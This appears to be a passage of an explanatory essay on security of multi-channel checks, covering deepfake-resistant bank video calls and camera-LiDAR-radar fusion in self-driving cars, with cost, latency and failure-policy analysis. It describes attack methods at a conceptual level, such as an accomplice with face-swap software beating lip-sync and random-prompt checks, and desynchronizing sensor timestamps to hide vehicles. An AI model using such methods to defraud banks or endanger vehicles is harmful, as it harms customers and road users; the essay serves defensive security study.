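The check makes it harder to combine a picture and a voice from different sources. It can't identify the speaker, since an impostor's lips match their own voice. It can't confirm the exact words either, because sounds such as "p", "b" and "m" look almost the same on the lips. A real call may also freeze, drop frames or change its delay, so the bank has to tolerate some mismatch, which gives a forger some leeway.

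### An unpredictable prompt

A genuine recording of the customer speaking passes the face, voice and synchrony checks together. Akhtar pointed out in 2012 that a video of the victim already contains blinking, facial expressions and head movements, so a check that only looks for these may accept it.

The bank can ask the caller to do something that no existing recording shows, such as reading out a random number or turning their head while they speak. There are a million six-digit numbers, so an attacker with recordings of the customer reading 50 of them would have the right one in only one of every 20,000 attempts on average.

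An attacker could also cut out single digits and join them, but the mouth and head would then jump between digits. The prompt and the synchrony check therefore work better together, because the prompt requires new speech and the synchrony check requires new video that matches it.

The bank also has to limit the time for the answer, or the attacker can prepare a fake before responding. A short limit causes problems for genuine customers who have a slow connection, stammer or need longer to read.

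### Callers made by one generator

Beating prompts and synchrony checks takes a lot of work if an attacker has to edit recordings by hand, but much less if the attacker has software that can generate the customer's face and voice on demand.

An attacker can fake face, voice and movement together by putting an accomplice in front of a camera and using software to replace the accomplice's face with the customer's and convert their voice. Because the accomplice is really speaking, the lip movements and sound come from the same performance, and the attacker only has to compensate for any difference in processing time between the two. The accomplice can also read out a random number or turn their head when asked. The accomplice serves the same purpose as the single physical object in the joint attacks on cars.

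Other software, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 (both released in 2025), can take a description and generate video of people speaking together with matching sound. Generating a clip in advance is easier than answering live, but a clip is enough if the victim only watches and listens.

Such generators undermine synchrony detectors in particular. Many detectors are trained on older fakes, made by replacing the sound of an existing video or redrawing only the mouth. If a generator produces the whole scene and its sound together, the mismatch between them may be too small to find. A high score on a benchmark of dubbed videos is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch newer fakes. A bank would have to test its detector on the output of current generators, sent over an ordinary video call, and repeat the test when new generators appear.

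The generator changes almost every term in the cost model. Its makers have already paid for most of the development. The attacker still needs samples of the customer's face and voice, but has to spend little extra to make the two forgeries match, and the chances of each forgery succeeding are no longer nearly independent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that forging a face and a voice separately and matching them costs $1,000 per attempt, and that each passes 30% of the time, independently. Both pass in 9% of attempts, so a success costs about $11,100 on average. If a generator cuts the cost of an attempt to $50, and the face and voice always pass or fail together, both pass in 30% of attempts and a success costs about $167. The lower cost per attempt makes a success 20 times cheaper, and the dependence between the checks makes it about 3.3 times cheaper again, although neither check has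 become easier to fool on its own.

A fraud against the engineering company Arup shows how persuasive agreement between channels can be when one attacker controls them all. According to Hong Kong police, an employee there received a request for secret payments in early 2024, in a message supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video conference where all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million).

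The employee used the same reasoning as an automated agreement rule. Faces matched voices, and several apparent colleagues supported the same story. These confirmations added almost no evidence, because they all came through a call that the fraudsters had set up. The police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. If so, an unexpected question might have exposed it. A live impersonation could have survived the question, but probably not a call back to the impersonated officer's usual telephone number.

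### A signal from the speaker's body

Calling the person back helps because it uses a channel the attacker doesn't already control. A check can also require a signal that exists only where the real person is.

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2017) introduces a check of this kind, called VAuth. It protects assistants such as Siri, which may obey any voice their microphone picks up. A sensor in the user's glasses, earphone or necklace detects the vibrations of their body as they speak, and VAuth compares these with the sound that reaches the assistant's microphone. If the two don't match, the assistant ignores the command.

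A system can check that the voice reaching the microphone matches vibrations in the owner's body. A perfect copy of the owner's voice, played through a loudspeaker, doesn't produce those vibrations. The attacker would have to tamper with the sensor or its connection, get hold of the device, or make the owner speak.

Feng and colleagues tested VAuth with 18 users and 30 voice commands. It matched the signals almost perfectly, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, regardless of the user's language, accent or sensor position. It also stopped replayed recordings, impersonation and distorted voice commands. These results are good evidence for the principle, but 18 users is a small group, and the false-positive rate doesn't show how well VAuth would resist someone tampering with the sensor.

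If a bank added vibrations to its video calls, it would need to know that the signal came from a particular sensor it had registered for that customer. Otherwise, an attacker who can generate a voice could probably calculate plausible vibrations from it and send them along with the picture and the sound. The sensor could prove its identity by signing its data with a secret key that never leaves the sensor. If the caller's phone held the key instead, someone who took over the phone could forge all three channels.

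The table compares how the checks should hold up in principle, assuming that each works as intended.

| Check | Old recording of the customer | Live face and voice generator | What else the attacker could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and voice match | Can pass | Can pass | Forging only the trait with the most influence |
| Lips match the sound | Can pass if both come from one recording | Can pass | Using the permitted delay |
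| Reply to an unpredictable prompt | Fails | Can pass if fast enough | Asking for more time |
| Vibrations from a registered sensor | Fails | Fails | Stealing the sensor or registering a new one |

On a video call, one generator can produce a person's face, voice, lip movement and head movement, so these aren't four independent channels, although they would be hard to forge together in a bank branch. If the check also requires a registered device, the attacker has to gain access to a particular object, and improvements in generated video don't make that any easier. Confirmation in an app on the customer's own phone has the same advantage, as long as the attacker doesn't control that phone. A visit to a branch has it too, but takes much more time.

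### Privacy

Adding a trait means collecting more data about every customer, though nobody will ever try to impersonate most of them. If that data is stolen, customers can't replace their faces as they would a password. A database of faces, voices and fingerprints is more useful to a thief than one that holds a single trait, especially if it contains the original recordings, because a generator could use them as samples.

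These traits are not secret. Akhtar notes that attackers can photograph a face from a distance or find pictures on social networks, and that people leave fingerprints on things they touch. The security of a biometric check therefore depends more on detecting forgeries than on keeping the trait hidden.

The checks differ in how much data they need to store. A bank needs a stored sample to recognise a voice. A synchrony check compares two signals from the same call, and both can be deleted afterwards. A vibration check can in principle also work without stored data. But a sensor that someone wears all day could reveal when they speak, and a video call may show their home and family. Processing the vibrations on the device and sending only the result would reduce the sensor's privacy risk.

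### People who cannot supply a trait

Using several traits can make a system accessible to more people. Lecture slides by Kittler, a biometrics researcher, list wider coverage of the population and a choice of trait among the reasons for using more than one. Someone whose fingerprints are too worn to register could use their face instead.

That benefit depends on the agreement rule. If 2% of customers can't supply a usable voice and 1% can't supply a usable face (invented figures), a bank that accepts either excludes at most 1%. A bank that requires both excludes between 2% and 3%. The excluded customers fail every time, unlike someone who is refused once because of a noisy line. They may include people who can't speak, people whose voice has changed through illness, and people who cover their face. Requiring a wearable sensor would also exclude people who can't afford one or don't want one.

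A bank therefore needs another way to serve them, and an attacker can ask for it too. Suppose the main check lets in 0.1% of attackers, but anyone who claims to have lost their voice can answer two security questions instead, and 20% of attackers know the answers. Attackers will choose the questions and succeed 20% of the time, so the face and voice checks will give little protection. An alternative that relies on a registered device or a visit to a branch can be about as secure as the main check, but it makes more work for the customers who already have the most difficulty.

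## Equipment, calibration and delay

A bank can usually check a caller's voice through the microphone already in the caller's phone. A carmaker adding another channel has to fit a sensor to every car and keep it aligned with the others, and the car has to wait for the sensor's data before each decision.

### What each new channel adds

Some costs recur with every car. The sensor needs a clear view, a power supply and a connection fast enough to carry its data. The factory has to measure its position and angle relative to the other sensors, and a garage may have to repeat this calibration after replacing a bumper or windscreen. Somebody also has to clean the sensor and replace it when it fails.

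Carmakers don't have to calibrate every pair of sensors separately, because they can measure each sensor against a common reference. The car that recorded the nuScenes dataset had six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. That makes 66 pairs, but 11 measurements are enough with one sensor as the reference. However, errors can add up. If two sensors are each half a degree off in opposite directions, their measured positions for an object 20 metres away will differ by about 35 centimetres.

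The developer pays for the software mainly once per design, including a separate network for each modality if the system uses late fusion.

Training a fusion network also requires recordings in which all the sensors captured the same scene at the same time. A large collection of ordinary photographs can't teach a network how images relate to LiDAR points, and simulation is an imperfect substitute. When Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, needed test data, they rejected simulators because these didn't model accurately how strongly surfaces reflect laser light. They used real recordings instead, but the available labels limited them to five frames a second. (Adversarial training adds further computing costs.)

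The number of tests grows fastest as channels are added. If each channel can be normal, missing, late or under attack, three channels have 4³ = 64 combinations of states, and a fourth raises this to 256. The developer then has to decide which combinations to repeat at night, in rain and at different speeds.

### What the sensors cost

LiDAR prices have fallen quickly. In the table, the prices of driver-assistance LiDARs come from *激光雷达半年考“交卷*, a Chinese newspaper report by 刘 (2026). The other figures are total revenue divided by the number of LiDARs shipped, using published results from Hesai (2025), Hesai (2026) and RoboSense (2026). Amounts reported only in yuan are converted at about 6.8 to the dollar.

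| Average per LiDAR | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyond, driver-assistance models | $662 | $443 | – |
| Hesai, driver-assistance models | $575 | $265 | – |
| Hesai, total revenue | – | $253 (third quarter) | $202 (second quarter) |
| RoboSense, total revenue | – | – | $209 (first half) |

Revenue per LiDAR is only a rough guide to what a carmaker pays, because it includes sales of other products and because 39% of RoboSense's LiDARs went into robots and other applications outside driver assistance. But KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* gives a similar price, $200, for one mass-produced Hesai model, the ATX. Hesai was aiming for $500 when it began a development project in 2022.

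In November 2025, the LiDAR maker Hesai said it expected each Level 3 car to have three to six LiDARs, worth roughly $500 to $1,000 in total. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, with a person ready to take over. For 100,000 cars, the LiDARs would cost $50–100 million before installation, though Hesai has an interest in predicting high demand. Some of these LiDARs cover blind spots, so they may not measure the same obstacle and can't always confirm each other's readings.

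Khan and colleagues say that cameras are cheaper than both LiDARs and radars, but don't give prices. At around $200, a LiDAR may no longer be the largest expense. A carmaker that sells few cars of each model has to spread the cost of recordings, software and tests over fewer vehicles.

### Where the delay comes from

A decision based on several sensors takes five steps:

1. The sensors capture the scene. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, give typical rates of 30 to 60 times a second for cameras and 10 to 20 for LiDARs. A LiDAR may therefore take up to 100 milliseconds to register something new.
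2. The data travel to the computer, which may have to wait for the slowest channel.
3. The software aligns the channels by pairing data with similar timestamps. A common method accepts the closest pair if the timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance.
4. One or more networks process the data, a step known as inference.
5. The software compares the results and applies the agreement rule.

With late fusion, separate networks can run in parallel, each starting as soon as its own data arrive. The slowest branch then sets the time:

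$$T = \max_i\,(a_i + m_i) + c$$

Here aᵢ is the time until channel i's data are ready, mᵢ is the time its network takes to process them, and c is the time for alignment and comparison. If the networks run one after another, their processing times add up.

In an example with invented figures, the camera's data are ready after 20 milliseconds, the radar's after 30 and the LiDAR's after 50. The camera network takes 40 milliseconds, the radar network 10 and the LiDAR network 50, and the comparison takes 5.

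| Arrangement | Time to decision | Distance travelled at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60 ms | 1.8 m |
| Three networks in parallel | 105 ms | 3.15 m |
| Camera, then LiDAR, then radar | 125 ms | 3.75 m |

In the parallel arrangement, a faster camera network would not shorten the delay, because the comparison has to wait for the LiDAR. Running the networks in parallel also requires a computer that can handle all three at once. If they compete for one processor, they slow each other down and much of the advantage disappears.

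The consistency check itself can be fast. In *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026) measured AION, which tests whether camera and LiDAR data come from the same moment. It took 3.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and an RTX 2080 Ti, an older graphics card. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 10 centimetres in that time. Detectors that run 10 to 20 times a second have 50 to 100 milliseconds for each frame, so the check uses 3.3% to 6.5% of that time.

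That figure covers only AION's own parts. In the test, AION reused features the detector had already computed. A car whose detector didn't provide suitable features would need additional networks to produce them.

### What a mismatch of 50 milliseconds does

If a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and its LiDAR data are 50 milliseconds older than its camera image, the LiDAR places the vehicle 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 metres too far away.

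If the vehicle is 4.5 metres long, the LiDAR's box and an up-to-date box share 3 metres of length and together cover 6 metres. Their overlap is 3/6, or 0.5, which is a common threshold. For an oncoming vehicle that also travels at 30 metres a second, the displacement doubles to 3 metres and the overlap falls to 1.5/7.5, or 0.2. A strict check would treat the two boxes as different vehicles, even though both sensors are working correctly.

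The developer could lower the threshold to 0.2 so that the boxes match. But when the sensors happen to be well synchronised, an attacker could then place a false vehicle up to 3 metres from the real one and still pass the check. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit would be 1.5 metres.

Correcting the data is usually better. The software can multiply the closing speed by the time difference and move the LiDAR's box by the result. If the speed estimate is accurate to within 2 metres a second, the remaining error is at most 10 centimetres, so the threshold can stay strict.

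A learned detector can make a similar correction. Fan, Zuo and colleagues from the robotaxi company Zoox attach a time offset to each LiDAR and radar point that gives its age relative to the camera image (*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, 2025). The network can then account for delays instead of assuming perfect synchronisation.

Both methods rely on correct timestamps. If an attacker changes the timestamps, the software will correct the data by the wrong amount or not at all.

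### Attacks that change only the timing

Someone who forges two sensor signals from outside the car has to synchronise them, but an attacker inside the car's network can do damage by putting accurate data out of sync. In the attack that Shahriar and colleagues call DejaVu, the images and LiDAR scans are all real, but the attacker makes the car combine a current image with an old scan, or the reverse, by disturbing the sensors' shared clock, falsifying timestamps or resending old data as new.

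The table shows what happened to average precision for cars when the researchers delayed the data of two camera-LiDAR detectors by a single frame.

| Detector | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | Almost unchanged | 9.7 | About as low as with the LiDAR alone |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | 7.4% lower | 30.5 | 9.6 |

Each MVXNet frame lasts about a tenth of a second. BEVFusion's test data have labels for only two frames a second, so its delay may have been as long as half a second.

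With old LiDAR data, the detectors tend to draw boxes where the cars used to be, and a box too far from the car's current position counts as wrong. The falls in score therefore don't mean that the detectors missed most of the cars, but for a car about to brake, misplacing a vehicle can be as dangerous as missing it.

BEVFusion's last result is a problem for any agreement rule. When both sensors are late by the same amount, their data match but are out of date, so comparing them doesn't reveal the delay.

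Which sensor matters most depends on the task. A system that tracked cars from frame to frame lost 73% of its accuracy score when the camera was three frames late. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered the score by only 1.4%, but delaying them by different random amounts lowered it by 60.5%.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested the attack on a network of four small computers that replayed recorded sensor data. The computer that combined the data accepted pairs whose timestamps differed by up to 0.1 seconds. After the attacker took over the shared clock, the timestamps still met this limit, even though the data had been captured more than 0.1 seconds apart.

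In a driving simulator, an attack using old LiDAR data made the Autoware driving system hit an oncoming truck in one run and, in another, brake for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs didn't test agreement between sensors, because the simulated car had three LiDARs and its only camera was for reading traffic lights.

The attack is harder to carry out than these results may suggest. The attacker needs to know how the system works and to have access to the car's internal network through a diagnostic port, a software flaw or a tampered part. The study didn't test the attack on a real car, where normal variations in delay could make precise timing difficult.

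### Which detectors cope best with late data

Finkenzeller and colleagues compared four detectors that combine a camera and a LiDAR in different ways. The table shows the share of vehicles each detector found in city traffic. A vehicle counted as found if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by more than 0.5.

| Detector | Type of fusion | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
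|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Late | 84% | 22% | 20% |
| Frustum ConvNet | Camera first, then LiDAR | 67% | 21% | 21% |
| EPNet | Intermediate | 89% | 80% | 23% |
| VirConv-L | Early | 83% | 81% | 76% |

On a motorway, CLOCs went from finding 87% of vehicles to finding none when either sensor was late. The test car was travelling at about 100 km/h, so it moved about 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds. That is longer than most cars, so the late sensor's box for a vehicle may not overlap the other sensor's box.

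When only the camera was delayed, CLOCs still had current LiDAR data with accurate distances. It still missed the vehicles, probably because their LiDAR positions no longer matched the camera image. By delaying one channel, an attacker can therefore hide objects from a system that checks whether its channels agree, even if another channel is accurate and up to date.

Late fusion suits an explicit agreement rule best, but the late-fusion detector was one of the two that handled delays worst, and the early-fusion detector handled them best. The experiment included only one detector of each type, so it can't show whether the stage of fusion caused the difference.

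The finding that late LiDAR data do more harm than late images has better support. *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result for another camera-LiDAR system, without an attacker. For object detection, a carmaker with a limited budget should probably secure the LiDAR's timing first.

### Detecting a delay

The most direct defence is to protect the timestamps. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signing them cryptographically, numbering the messages and comparing several independent clocks. If the car still detects a mismatch, it could slow down and keep more distance from other vehicles.

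A signature can't help if the sensor's own clock is already wrong, so the same group developed AION to judge timing from the content of the data. It works like this:

1. A small network converts each image and each LiDAR scan into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes the lists similar if the image and scan come from the same moment, and less similar the further apart they are in time.
2. The software takes three recent images and three recent scans and calculates the similarity of every pair, which gives a 3 × 3 table.
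3. It finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity. Normally, this path runs along the diagonal, where each image meets the scan from the same moment.
4. If the best path leaves the diagonal or its total is too low, the software reports a possible attack.

The researchers tested seven delay patterns on two datasets. They measured the probability that AION scores a delayed sequence as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When only one sensor was late, this probability averaged about 0.95.

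When both sensors were late, the reported average was 0.92, but this leaves out the two patterns AION handled worst. Including them lowers it to about 0.75. An attacker who has read the paper would freeze both sensors for the same period. The result for that pattern was only 0.13 on one dataset and 0.10 on the other, which means AION usually rated the attack as less suspicious than normal driving.

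Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding other sources, such as motion sensors. If the camera and LiDAR both show a motionless scene while the motion sensors show the vehicle moving at 30 metres a second, at least one source must be wrong.

### Ways to lower the bill

Using a car's existing wheel-speed and acceleration sensors as a cross-check saves money, because it requires software but little or no new equipment. These sensors measure only the car's own movement, so they can reveal a frozen scene but can't confirm that a pedestrian is ahead. An attacker who controls the car's internal network might also forge their readings.

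Many cars already have a LiDAR. 刘 reports that carmakers in China installed more than 1.3 million in passenger cars in the first four months of 2026. A manufacturer that has fitted one for driver assistance can also use it to check the camera without paying for another. However, the sensor may not cover every direction the check needs, and the developer has to accept a position and performance chosen for driver assistance.

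A defender can also check the extra channel only for high-stakes decisions. Suppose a bank asks for confirmation on a registered device only when a caller wants to transfer more than $1,000, which happens in 5% of calls. If confirmation takes 30 seconds, this adds an average of 1.5 seconds per call instead of 30. An attacker can respond by making ten transfers of $900, so the bank also has to limit the total a caller can transfer without confirmation.

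In a car, selective checking saves computing time, but the sensor must still be bought because it has to be ready whenever the system needs it. The decisions that need checking are often the most urgent. If the car checks the LiDAR only after the camera detects an obstacle, emergency braking has to wait for the second result.

The defence also depends on which channel triggers the check. If the LiDAR only confirms obstacles that the camera detects, the car is in effect using an "all" rule, which is weak against hiding attacks. To protect against these attacks, the LiDAR has to check for obstacles even when the camera detects none.

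Frustum ConvNet has the same weakness by design. It finds possible objects in the camera image, then examines only the LiDAR points in those directions, so the LiDAR can't reveal an object the camera has missed. This can be faster than analysing all the LiDAR points, even though the two steps run one after the other, because the LiDAR network has much less data to process.

Developers could instead run the full comparison less often. If a car receives ten frames a second and compares the channels only on every fifth, the comparison needs a fifth of the computing. But the checks are then half a second apart, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 15 metres in that time.

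Finally, developers can make the networks smaller and faster by storing their parameters with fewer digits, a method called quantisation. Nakano and colleagues found that quantisation affected resistance to attacks differently for images and sound, and they suggest choosing the precision separately for each. A compressed network may be more or less robust than the original, so developers have to repeat the attack tests on the version that will run in the car.

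## What happens when channels disagree

A car or bank that compares several channels needs a plan for when they conflict. Nearly all conflicts happen without an attacker, but the plan still matters for security because an attacker who can't make the channels agree on something false may be able to prevent a correct agreement.

### Innocent disagreements

Low sun can blind a camera without affecting the LiDAR. Fog interferes with both but has little effect on the radar. A parked van may hide a child from a camera in the bumper but not from a LiDAR on the roof. Any sensor can break, ice over or collect dirt. On the bank's video call, a customer may have a cold or sit in a dark room.

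Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, described in a talk a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the LiDAR clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside (Electrek, *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*, 2026).

Engineers can prevent some conflicts. Waymo (2026) says that its newest cars clean their own sensors and that it redesigned its LiDAR to avoid distorted points near highly reflective signs. When the channels conflict anyway, the system has four options:

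- reject the claim
- fall back on a more cautious mode or a different check
- ask a human
- trust one channel over the others

Wrongly rejecting an input is more dangerous for a car than for a bank, because the bank annoys a customer while the car keeps driving toward a pedestrian. In Dolgov's dust storm, a car that required the camera to confirm LiDAR detections would have ignored the pedestrian.

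### How often each rule refuses a genuine event

Suppose that each of three channels fails to confirm a genuine event 2% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must confirm it, the system wrongly refuses

$$1 - 0.98^3 = 5.88\%$$

of genuine events. If two confirmations are enough, it refuses only when at least two channels fail:

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

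The table sets these figures beside the success rates of the invented phantom attack from the cost model.

| Rule | Genuine events refused | False events accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.88% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 25% |
| Any one | 0.0008% | 72% |

Requiring two of the three channels to agree, instead of all three, cuts wrongful refusals by a factor of about 50 but lets in about eight times as many forgeries. The all-three rule refuses genuine events almost three times as often as a single channel would, and requiring a fourth channel of the same quality to agree as well would raise that refusal rate to 7.76%.

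The assumption that sensors fail independently is as doubtful here as it was for attacks. Suppose fog blocks the camera and the LiDAR together 1% of the time, and each sensor's total failure rate, including other faults, is still 2%. The two-of-three rule now refuses 1.05% of genuine events, nearly nine times as many as before, while the "all" rule refuses slightly fewer than before, 4.93%. A developer who measures each sensor's failure rate separately would not notice these changes.

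A second attempt can help. If a bank with an "all" rule lets a refused caller try once more, and the two attempts are independent, it turns away only 0.35% of genuine customers. An attacker's chance rises from 3% to 5.9%, still far below the 25% under a two-of-three rule. But a customer with a broken microphone will fail both times, and an attacker may learn something from the first refusal. A car can compare the next few frames instead, though fog and dirt usually last much longer.

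### Why most alarms are false

A bank might treat every refusal as a possible attack and pass it to an employee. How many of these alarms are real depends mainly on how common attacks are:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

Here a is the share of calls that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and f is the share of genuine calls that raise one.

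Suppose the bank uses three checks with the error rates above, and one call in 10,000 is an attack. A million calls would then include 100 attacks.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97 | 58,802 | 0.16% |
| Two of three | 75 | 1,184 | 6.0% |

Under the "all" rule, the checks catch 97% of attacks, but about 600 of every 601 flagged callers have done nothing wrong. For half of the alarms to be real, attacks would have to make up 5.7% of all calls.

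If an employee needs five minutes for each alarm, the "all" rule creates about 4,900 hours of work per million calls, or roughly 51 hours for each attack found. The two-of-three rule creates 105 hours, or 1.4 hours per attack found, but misses 25 attacks instead of three. These figures also depend on the employee recognising every attack, and someone who has just approved several hundred genuine customers in a row may well approve an attacker too.

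False alarms are an even bigger problem in a car. A car that compares its sensors ten times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. Most drivers would never experience an attack, so they would learn to ignore the warning.

A quieter warning is less of a nuisance but easier to miss. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us*, a Romanian news report, makes this point about a warning Tesla shows when its cameras perform poorly. Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed the sound, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has asked the company to justify the change.

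### Breaking agreement without forging anything

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system doesn't have to forge inputs that agree across channels. Dirt on a lens, a bright light or noise on the line may be enough to stop one channel from confirming anything. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unusable without taking control of it.

If an attacker blinds one channel, an "all" rule refuses every genuine event. A two-of-three rule then needs both remaining channels to agree, so it refuses 3.96% of genuine events, up from 0.12%. An "any" rule refuses only 0.04%. The "all" rule is therefore the easiest to disrupt, although it protects best against forgery, and the attacker can choose whichever channel is easiest to blind.

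In their tests of camera-radar networks, Zhou and colleagues also applied an ordinary blur to the front camera's images, like that caused by dust on the lens. The table compares the strongest blur with a separate test in which they removed 70% of the radar points.

| Network | What it measures | Camera blurred | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection accuracy | −25% | −3% |
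| CRN | Detection accuracy | −25% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave | Average distance error | +417% | +3% |
| DORN | Average distance error | +96% | +2% |

The networks kept producing results when the camera images were blurred, but they missed objects or put boxes in the wrong places. As with motion blur, accurate radar data made up for little of the damage to the images.

An attacker wouldn't need to blind the camera completely. RADIANT's detection accuracy fell from 0.363 to 0.277 under medium blur and only to 0.272 under the strongest. However, the researchers altered images from only the front camera of a six-camera car, so objects in other directions may have kept the score from falling further. They also used recorded drives, so no car had to decide whether to brake.

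A system that checks whether its channels agree can react more abruptly, as CLOCs did when late data from one sensor made it miss every vehicle on the motorway.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

The damage from a blinded sensor depends on how the system responds, and an attacker who knows the fallback policy can trigger it on purpose.

| Policy | What an attacker gains by triggering it | What limits the gain |
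|---|---|---|
| Stop | A stationary car at a place the attacker chooses | Leaving the traffic lane before stopping |
| Slow down | Delay, and a slow car among fast ones | A shorter braking distance and more time to resolve the conflict |
| Continue on the remaining channels | Fewer channels to forge | Lower speed and a short trip to a safe place |
| Hand over to a human | A driver who must react without preparation | An early, clear warning |

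Stopping most helps an attacker who wants to block a road, trap a passenger or cause a collision from behind, even though it seems the safest choice. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two fatal crashes in the United States involved Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. The crashes show that a stationary car can be in great danger, but they are not evidence of an attack or a sensor conflict, because Tesla redacted the reasons.

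An attacker can also repeat the trick with little effort. If a fleet of robotaxis stops for every blocked sensor, a few people with mud could stop service across a city. Dolgov said that a single leaf on a sensor can stop a robot. He then showed a Waymo car that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

Continuing on the remaining channels avoids this problem but makes forgery easier. Suppose a car requires all three sensors to confirm an obstacle but ignores any sensor that seems blocked. With all three working, the phantom attack from the cost model succeeds in 3% of attempts. An attacker who can reliably blind the radar, the hardest sensor to deceive, has to fool only the camera and the LiDAR, which works in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of attempts. If the car needs only one of those two to confirm the obstacle, the attack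 succeeds in 65% of attempts. Blinding the radar is a denial-of-service attack that makes the car apply an easier rule. Similarly, an attacker may tell a bank they have lost their voice so that it asks security questions instead of checking their voice.

Of the possible responses to a disagreement, slowing down often helps the attacker least. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres a second but only 19 metres from half that speed. Slowing down also gives the car more time to collect readings that may settle the conflict. The car can continue on the remaining channels while it slows, and the lower speed limits the harm if the attacker forges those channels. But a car that suddenly halves its speed on a motorway is itself a hazard.

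Handing over to a human works only if the warning comes in time. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 90 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to take control. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine crashes in which glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras used by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that needs supervision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In each one, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. None of these policies can help until the system detects that a channel has failed.

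### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said at the time that camera-based vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that radar added more noise than useful information.

In 2025, he made a broader argument, quoted by Stocktwits: "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, which one wins? He concluded that the ambiguity increases risk and claimed this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. In February 2026, Waymo said its fully autonomous service covered an expanding network of freeways, so the example no longer supports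 his argument.

In January 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" (Tesla North, *Tesla AI Chief*, 2026). He thinks the cameras already collect enough information and the hard part is extracting it.

Tesla still held this position in late 2026, despite the acknowledged limits of its cameras. In October, Musk said that pets, which are hard to see in the dark, limited Tesla's robotaxis at night (Lambert 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. In the release notes, it promised better detection of small animals and better handling of speed in bad weather, and attributed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions to a new image-processing network (Teslarati 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*). These claims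 are Tesla's own and describe better software rather than new sensors.

### Waymo's case for several sensors

Waymo uses cameras, LiDAR and radar together. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says of cameras that "they aren't enough" for safe, fully autonomous driving at scale. Waymo says it combines the sensors for redundancy and because each measures something the others measure poorly or not at all.

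Dolgov stressed the second reason and said that the sensors are "not backups to each other". He argues that with weaker sensing, safety stops improving too early for a system meant to be much safer than a human driver. He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. He also argues that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so rapid early progress is a poor guide to how reliable a system will eventually be.

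Waymo's answer to Musk's question is that the system doesn't have to choose one sensor over another. A separate network processes each sensor's data, and the system then combines the results into one view of the surroundings. This is closer to intermediate fusion than to a vote. Waymo has also added an independent safety layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo doesn't describe this layer as comparing sensors.

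### Ordinary safety

Musk is right that extra sensors create conflicts, which a badly designed system can mishandle. If a camera and a radar each raise one false alarm per 10,000 kilometres, at different times, a car that brakes for either will brake wrongly twice as often as a car with one sensor. But if each also misses 2% of real obstacles independently, the car with both misses only 0.04%. Removing the radar eliminates its false alarms, but also its detections of obstacles the camera misses.

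In principle, adding a sensor can't make a system perform worse on average if the exact reliability of each sensor is available, because the system can ignore a sensor that doesn't help. Real systems have to estimate that reliability, which changes with the weather. The dispute is therefore partly about how well software can make that estimate.

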